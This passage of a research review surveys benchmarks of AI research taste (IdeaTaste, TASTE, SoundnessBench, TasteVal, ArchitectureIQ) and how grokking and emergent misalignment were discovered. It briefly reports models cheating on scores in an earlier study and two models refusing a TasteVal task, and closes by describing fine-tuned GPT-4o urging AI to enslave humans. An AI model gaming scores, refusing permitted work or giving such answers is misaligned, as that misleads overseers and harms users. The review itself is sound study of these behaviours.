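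To compare ideas, a model split each abstract into five parts: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decided, part by part, whether two documents agreed. Papers often share a motivation but rarely an approach, so rarer agreements counted for more:

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of human papers whose part *i* matches some other human paper. A part that matches half the time has a weight of 1, and one that matches a sixteenth of the time has a weight of 4.

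By this measure, the proposals covered about 2% of the content of the ideas in the 2026 papers. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another and found coverage of about 12%, so the agents reached 18% of the human level. The agents reached 26% of the human level in choosing which papers to cite.

The comparison favors the human researchers, because each set of 300 proposals was compared with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, whose authors could also read each other's work during 2026. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only slightly before leveling off, and the gap remained.

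The agents matched human papers on problems much more often than on approaches. For example, some language models consist of many subnetworks called experts, which a small device has to keep fetching from slow storage. One 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent's proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at turning a recognized problem into a concrete approach.

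Their figures support this only in part, because human papers also match each other less often on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 1% to 3.5% of the human papers' problems, depending on the area and setup, whereas other human papers matched 19% to 28%. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, reached roughly a third of the human level on both problems and approaches. The agents could cover a community's broad topics well when they were assigned topics and saw each other's proposals, but they seldom proposed the specific problems that people went on to study.

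They also tended to propose new methods, which made up at least 99% of the proposals from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This matters for deep learning science, where a finding is usually an analysis of how existing networks behave.

Matching human ideas is a doubtful test of a research question. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a high match does not imply quality, since matching a weak paper counts as much as matching a strong one. In their study, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but eleven blind reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49 for the human papers.

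Vague ideas may be part of the explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models predict later research on 52 topics. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while a newer Qwen3.5 model scored lower. Qwen2.5's forecasts were also judged broader in a separate assessment made without knowledge of the outcomes. Broad forecasts are more likely to come true, but Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from breadth.

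An agent that proposes a question its community was going to ask anyway saves some time but does not change the field's direction. Alon advises scientists to ask which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. *Research Taste Exercises*, by Chris Olah, who first saw the induction-head bump, asks researchers where they disagree with their own community's taste. An agent that was good at finding questions its community would not ask would score badly on *IdeaTaste*.

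A low match could therefore mean that the agents had found good questions that people overlooked. Zhong and colleagues found little sign of this in the blind review. Reviewers scored unmatched proposals lower than matched ones for expected success (47 against 54) but nearly the same overall (38 against 39). Published papers scored 71 for expected success, but they had an advantage because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, so the study doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

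Every agent in these comparisons looked for its questions in published papers. The induction-head question came from a bump in the researchers' own loss curve, which no paper had reported at the time.

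## Judging which proposals are worth pursuing

The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study could try each idea in under two hours, so they did not have to pick out the good ones in advance. Most research does not allow this. A researcher with ten open questions and a budget for one has to choose before seeing any results, and a poor choice can waste months.

To test whether a model chooses well, evaluators need a way to decide which proposals were promising. They have used experts' preferences, later citations by other researchers, and the results of carrying out the ideas.

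Expert preferences can be collected immediately for any proposal, including those that nobody will ever pursue. But experts often disagree, and the experts in a field can share a mistake. As on *IdeaTaste*, a model scored on its agreement with experts would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

Citations combine the reactions of many more people. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark, treats citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as its sign of good taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), who cite the benchmark in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations also reflect how well known the authors are and where they published, and that citations take years to accumulate. Some groups nevertheless train models to predict such signals. Citations also exist only for published work, so they cannot show whether a rejected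 proposal would have succeeded.

Carrying out a proposal and measuring the result comes closest to telling a researcher what they want to know, but it takes the most resources. The result also depends partly on the skill of whoever does the work. Judging ideas by their results can also favor unambitious ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on the results of their own ideas converged on safe, simple ones, which raised the average result but not the best.

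### Agreement with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as why defenses against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues kept 45 of the questions. For each one, Opus 4.6 drafted about 80 new proposals, and several rounds of filtering reduced them to three. All 135 proposals had passed the same model's quality filter, which probably made them harder to tell apart than a random batch.

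Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them worked on each question. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's judgments with those of the pair that researcher had not talked to.

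Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but agreement on judgments held with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. The discussions seem to have helped researchers recognize which of their judgments deserved confidence, without bringing them closer to outsiders in general.

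Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. More often, the two researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize (23%), or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%). These last two kinds of disagreement are closer to what people mean by a difference in taste.

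The benchmark contains only clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated how often other researchers would agree with these labels. For each pair of proposals, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher outside the discussion and checked which scored higher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label 77% of the time across 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

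Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, the most of the 19 models tested. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of those was clearly better or worse than chance. This is consistent with *rTaste*, where agents gained no measurable benefit from ranking their own experiments.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A score on 92 pairs is imprecise. Its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from one sample of pairs to another, is

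$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

where *p* is the share of pairs the model got right and *n* is the number of pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so Fable 5's 60% is compatible with anything from 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats the pairs as independent and the same proposal can appear in ten of them.

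Fable 5 was also the best of many models. If 19 models had guessed at random, independently of one another, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 has any ability at this task. Better evidence is that its score rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. When it had to rate one proposal at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model in that comparison improved with more reasoning in both formats.

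The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported. The 77% estimate also has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 17-point gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. The researchers probably agree with the labels more often than Fable 5 does, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

Models that do well on other tasks do not reliably judge proposals well. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE. A model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so the ranking of models within that range means little.

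Part of the gap may exist because the models didn't fully follow the rubric. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But 42% of the models' explanations relied on that question when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs with different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

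Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worst, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

### What the preferences are worth

The researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that some proposals lay outside the researchers' specialties, and reply that keeping only strongly confident judgments reduces the problem. That is reasonable for unfamiliar topics, but it doesn't help with a flaw that takes an hour to find.

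The models might also have done better with more help. TASTE compares models that judged proposals without discussion to researchers who had discussed each one with a colleague. Before those discussions, the researchers hardly agreed with one another. A reasoning model can argue both sides by itself, but when Baig and colleagues varied how long models could think, only Fable 5 clearly benefited from more time. Showing models examples of researchers' past judgments helped only some of them, and the explanations suggest that models often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked. A debate between several models might work better, but Baig and colleagues didn't try one.

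A deeper objection is that researchers can prefer the wrong proposal. Baig and colleagues answer that much of AI safety has no measurable outcome to check against, such as research on risks from systems that do not exist yet. They therefore looked for cases where people agree. They also argue that a model that predicts expert judgments could replace researchers' feedback in everyday work. Such a model would be useful, but it would reproduce the researchers' mistakes.

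### What the authors would do next

Trehan and Chopra used a different kind of expert preference, the next steps that authors recommend in their own papers. They built 80 pairs of next steps from 19 machine learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. They gave each model a project's goal, its results so far and two next steps, one from the project's own paper and one from a similar paper. One project trained agents to search the biomedical literature. Its authors wanted to give the agents tools for tasks such as following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

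Eight models answered each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers, and the other step both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. All eight are older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

Ten people tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order, and picked the authors' step in 61% of their 95 choices. If we count each model's two answers to a pair separately, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, picked the authors' step 76% of the time on the full set. This rough comparison gives no sign that people were better at the task. Agreeing with the authors may not require much judgment, though, since a rule that always picked the step worded more like the project description would have matched them in 80% of pairs.

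The disagreements are more informative, because the models often shared them. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the other step in both orders. They tended to choose work on scaling and generalization. Given a new method for adapting language models, GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed the authors' plan to build it into existing software as engineering, and chose to test whether the method generalized.

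Trehan and Chopra do not call these choices errors. The alternative was a real research plan from another paper and may have been better. They also found that most disagreements persisted when they changed the prompt, even when they asked the models to predict what the authors would choose.

### When people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang, at Stanford, have compared experts' first impressions of research ideas with what happened later. Their first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, covered only the first impressions. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system searched the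 literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament.

Reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the researchers'. *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post about the study, gives average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of ten.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who carried them out. Reviewers scored the finished projects. The table shows how the scores changed from the idea stage, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

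| Change in average score after execution | Model's ideas | Researchers' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. On expected effectiveness, its ideas started well ahead, at 6.00 against 4.83, and finished behind, at 4.13 against 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

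Random assignment makes it unlikely that the researchers' ideas went to more skilled people. A more likely explanation is that reviewers who see only an idea have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results. On average, the reviewers who saw only the ideas judged those from people well but rated those from the model far too generously.

Experts' opinions of an unexecuted idea can be biased, and the bias can depend on who wrote it. This is a problem for any test that treats expert preference as the right answer. A model wrote all of the proposals in TASTE, so if researchers overrate them all by the same amount, their preferences between any two do not change. But some proposals may sound more convincing than others without being better, and nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals to check.

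Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is several generations behind current models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ideas from a model like Fable 5.2. The finding that reviewers misjudged the ideas is less likely to be outdated, because newer models write more persuasively and people still have to judge an idea before they see its results.

### Recognizing a weak plan

It may be impossible to know in advance whether an idea will succeed, but some plans have flaws that a careful reader can find before anyone runs them. A planned experiment may lack a proper comparison or measure something other than what its hypothesis is about. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect these flaws.

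They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and kept 1,099 papers whose reviewers had largely agreed on soundness, rating 641 as sound and 458 as weak. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. Twelve models, including the one that did the extraction, labeled each proposal as high or low in soundness.

With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for weak plans and 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been among the most balanced models, rejected every plan.

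The stricter prompt made the models reject more plans but did not, on average, make them better at telling weak plans from sound ones. Each model's score is the average of the share of weak plans it rejected and the share of sound plans it approved, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The twelve models averaged 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, though Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%. An evaluation system that searched the literature still approved nearly every plan at most of the cutoffs that Ho and colleagues tried.

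The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their views of the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged weak when given the ordinary prompt.

The published scores also give a rough human baseline, implying that the 12 researchers agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 plans. If the reviewers were right, the researchers rejected 92% of the weak plans but approved only 58% of the sound ones, an average of 75%. The best model on the same plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected 54% of the weak plans and approved 83% of the sound ones, an average of 69%. The difference in averages could be due to chance. The kinds of error differed more clearly, with the researchers tending to reject sound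 plans and the models tending to approve weak ones.

When each experiment is expensive, approving too many proposals is a worse error than rejecting too many. None of the 12 models is current, and newer ones may be stricter. The older ones could already detect gross errors. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis.

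## Choosing and reading experiments within a given problem

Choosing and reading experiments within a given problem is the part of research judgment with the strongest evidence of automation, most of it from TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn. A researcher already working on a problem can use each result to choose the next experiment, while someone judging a proposal on paper has one chance to be right. A model that approves too many weak plans might therefore still do well at this step if it learns quickly when they fail.

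### How TasteVal works

TasteVal's eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they did not use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. The score is the trained model's average loss on clean text in the nine languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the Chinese ones.

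The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task, searches the literature and describes an experiment in words, but cannot run experiments. A second agent, the Coder, implements the description on a single GPU and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it does not know whether a person or a model wrote the description. If the description leaves out an important decision, the Researcher has to supply it and resubmit.

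Each run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its solutions' scores on a validation set. The final result is the score of one chosen solution on a separate test set, which the Researcher never sees.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder with the same budgets. All had research experience related to their task and had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model's score is its average over six attempts per task. This favors the experts, because their best attempt is compared with a model's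 average.

### Two ways to score a run

*TastyBench* had argued that research taste matters for automating AI research because it makes computing power go further. TasteVal puts a number on this idea, the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the lower of the two runs' final scores. *C*(*s*) is the GPU time at which the stronger run first reached *s*, and for the weaker run it is the whole 40-hour budget.

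Suppose an expert finishes with a score after 40 hours, and a model passes that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Because the Researcher runs one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not that half the hardware would be enough.

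The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares only the final scores:

$$P = \frac{y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here *y* is a test score, and the naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. If the naive solution has a loss of 4.0, the expert's solution 3.6 and the model's 3.4, then the model's improvement is 1.5 times the expert's.

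### Models overtake the expert baseline

The table shows some of the 20 models in the main experiment. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Expert baseline | 1 | 1 |
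| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly more efficient than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one task, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changed their results.

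Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's score. From 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 5.0. They tested each model's release as a possible break in the trend, and two separate trend lines fitted best when split at the release of GPT-5.2. When they dropped the two newest models and resampled the data, 82% of the samples still showed a break. But the faster trend covers less than a year, and nobody knows how long it will last.

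The slower trend before the break depends on an indirect comparison. GPT-4 rarely reached even the score of an expert's first attempt, so a direct comparison with experts would not show how far behind it was. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the oldest models against GPT-4 and converted the results to the expert scale, using models they could compare with both GPT-4 and the experts.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have held models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the usual setup.

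### Why efficiency grew faster than final scores

The performance multiplier has grown much more slowly than the compute multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, with no significant change in December 2025. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, it rose by a factor of 1.6, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold.

Both trends can hold because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly later. GPT-5.2 finished with about 70% of the experts' improvement. Judging by its compute multiplier of 0.28, the experts reached that level after about 11 of their 40 hours and spent the other 29 on the remaining 30%. By the same rough arithmetic, Opus 5.5 matched the experts' final score after about 17 hours and improved only 14% further in its last 23. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so they are a more reliable guide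 to the shape of a typical run than to its details.

On the flat part of such a curve, a slightly better choice of experiments saves many hours but raises the final score only a little. If a score rose with the logarithm of computing time, for example, each doubling of efficiency would add the same amount to it. Forecasts of AI progress use the faster trend, which describes how soon a model reaches a given result. A doubling every three months on that trend does not mean that results become twice as good in that time.

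### How models and experts worked

Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one solution that worked and then used the rest of the budget to adjust its settings. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved on their best solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the models' solutions were new. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and sorted 540 final solutions into four classes. A "tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published components, a "modified" one changes the structure of a component, and an "invented" one contains a component absent from the literature. More efficient runs tended to have more composed and modified solutions, but none of the 540 was invented. The researchers also found no invented solutions among about 1,600 experiments,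 including failed ones, from the most efficient runs.

Like the models, the experts invented nothing. Their solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A task that allows 40 hours on one GPU may reward good combinations of known techniques. TasteVal therefore offers little evidence about whether models could invent a method for a problem that required one.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. In the runs that set the baseline, experts stopped an average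 of 5.4 experiments early, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1.

These habits hurt the models' performance on TasteVal only slightly, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that scoring would add little noise. They would matter more in deep learning science, where the finding is often the difference between two runs. A researcher who mistakes noise for an effect publishes a false claim, and an open-ended project has no test score to reveal the mistake.

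Some of the difference may come from effort. In a variant called ReAct-Super-Think, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early, and it canceled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. On six of the tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more. The confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain, but Opus 5.0's efficiency rose at each step from the lowest reasoning setting to this variant.

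Cheating does not explain the leading models' results. An auditing agent checked every solution for scores obtained in ways the task did not allow, and found none among the final solutions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a much better record than models had in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, perhaps because the Researcher could not touch the code and Jaffe and Sherburn had tried to break each task before using it.

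### When the score is hidden

In Anthropic's studies, people still chose the measure of success. To find out how much models depend on being given one, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it, and gave it no validation set.

When the models could not see the score, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models kept roughly half of their efficiency or slightly less, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score and might also have slowed down without it, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts under the same conditions.

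Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data for testing, and those scores often predicted the hidden ones poorly. So the newer model seems to have been better at devising a measurement as well as at improving a score, although the hidden score still defined success.

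Jaffe and Sherburn list several other ways in which their results could mislead:

| | Could overstate progress | Could understate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the multiplier | The tasks are quick to score and need only one GPU; they have a clean measure of success and require no coordination with others | The agents' setup received little tuning; an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's |
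| Speed of its growth | Choosing problems may improve more slowly; gains so far came from tuning and adapting known methods, which may run out | Runs allow one experiment at a time, whereas labs run many in parallel; labs may not yet train models for this skill |

The cost difference is a good reason to think that models could do better than they did here. For deep learning science, though, the choice of problem matters most. TasteVal gives every Researcher a problem and a score to improve. The induction-head researchers had neither when they noticed the bump in their loss curve. A model that is twice as efficient at lowering a loss might be no better at identifying the shape of the loss curve as a problem to study.

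### Predicting results

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model read an experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and predicted the new validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if scores had changed by 0.10 on average, a prediction that missed by 0.04 had an error of 0.4.

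Predicting that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model again gives a slightly different score. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo, so better forecasts probably do not explain much of the sudden rise in efficiency since December 2025.

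Forecasting is easier once a training run has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the first 20% of a run, together with its settings, description and code, and had them predict the rest of the curve. They used 682 real training runs and measured skill as

$$S = 1 - R$$

where *R* is the typical ratio between the forecast's error and the error from repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0 is no better than repeating that value, and 1 is a perfect forecast.

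On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as those from repeating the last value. The best curve-fitting program, which uses only the curve, scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, while the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the language model's advantage on reward curves came from reading the description and code. Knowledge of how training works therefore seems to help most when the curve alone provides little information.

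Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves could not show which version would do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly from a description of the change, while picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. In another pilot, using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to decide which pretraining runs to continue led to nearly the best final loss with 34% to 43% less training than keeping the current leaders. Models thus have much of the knowledge needed to stop an unpromising run, even though Fable 5.1 seldom did so on TasteVal. However, no method reliably recognized runs that would later fail, which are the ones a researcher would most like to stop.

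Picking a winner before any training begins is harder. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions, each describing an artificial dataset and three training recipes and asking which recipe will give the best test result. They ran every recipe with ten random seeds and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of the other two.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 76.0%. Guessing would give 33%. Ten machine learning researchers answered 50 of the questions and averaged 51%, with a best score of 66%. The models did much better when the recipes differed only in the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Opus 5 answered 86% of those questions correctly, compared with 61% when only the architecture differed. One of the best human participants scored 64% on architecture, and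 Ren and colleagues conclude that models are weaker than people there. But that participant answered only 22 such questions, too few for the three-point difference from Opus 5 to be meaningful. GPT-6 Astra's 38% is more clearly a poor score because it is close to what guessing would give.

Much of this apparent intuition can be written down as rules, at least for small networks and short training runs. Training in *ArchitectureIQ* lasts at most 2,048 steps, so the recipe that moves the weights furthest without making training unstable often performs best. Ren and colleagues used this idea to build a decision rule that answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, slightly more than any language model, although they developed it on the same benchmark. They also had Opus 5 write down principles as it solved practice questions. With up to 20 of these principles in its prompt, the much older GPT-4o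 improved from 53% to 68% on 50 questions, while Opus 5 gained little.

Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' answers, unlike on TasteVal, where a model that reasons for longer also has new results to consider. Their answers also depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues wrote pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe won on each. Anyone who ignored the dataset could get at most one question in each pair right. Claude Opus 5 picked the same recipe for both questions in all 25 pairs. GPT-6 Astra got both questions right in three pairs, about as many as expected from random guessing.

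## Recognizing a surprising result

When an experiment contradicts a researcher's prediction, the result may reveal something new about neural networks, as the bump in the loss curve did for induction heads. More often, the surprise comes from chance or a mistake in the code. The researcher therefore has to notice that a result is odd and then work out whether to believe it.

### How researchers noticed grokking

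In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours on a clock do after 12. The network saw half of the table during training, and the researchers tested it on the other half. It answered the training questions almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalizing to the test questions until about step 100,000. By about a million steps, it answered nearly all of the test questions correctly. The researchers named this late generalization grokking.

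The OpenAI team led by Alethea Power discovered grokking by accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) quotes a talk in which Power said that "one day, we got lucky", and reports that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a training run.

A script that followed ordinary practice would have missed grokking. Researchers usually stop training once the loss on test data starts to rise, because the network has probably begun to memorize. In the published division run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. A script that stopped at the first rise would have recorded an ordinary failure to generalize. A script that stopped at 100,000 steps, the budget for most experiments in the paper, would have recorded a similar and equally ordinary result, with near-perfect training accuracy and test accuracy little better than guessing.

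As the run continued, automatic testing showed the rest of the team that test accuracy had jumped, according to Quanta Magazine. People still had to decide whether to believe the result, since a jump like this could also mean that test answers had leaked into the training data. The team saw the same behavior with other tasks and networks, and it varied in a regular way that a leak would be unlikely to produce. On one task, when networks trained on about 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%.

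Some networks that failed to generalize in the study might have made a late jump with more training. For the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, no network generalized within its training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. We can't tell from a fixed budget whether such a network would never generalize or only needed longer.

### How researchers noticed emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behavior after narrow training on bad examples. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it while studying whether language models can describe behavior they have learned. They had trained a model on examples of people choosing gambles, and it described itself as "risk-seeking" although the data did not contain words like "risk". Next they trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests, each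 followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the researchers then asked the model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, it answered 40. "Then we thought, maybe it really is misaligned," Evans said.

As a first check, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist married to Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, so the check found no misalignment. The researchers then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Some answers recommended taking expired medication or said that AI should enslave humans. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never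 did.

A script that checked only the planned measurement would have recorded a success, because the project asked whether models can report what they have learned, and a model that wrote insecure code had rated its code as insecure. The script would also have stored the model's self-rating of 40, but only as another entry in a table. A standard test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests might then have found nothing wrong. Betley, quoted in the blog post *On emergent misalignment*, explains that the team took the 40 seriously because models had so far described their learned behavior quite accurately, so this low rating might be accurate too.

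The researchers then ran controls to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. These results make it unlikely that the test questions were at fault, and they suggest that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than its flaws.

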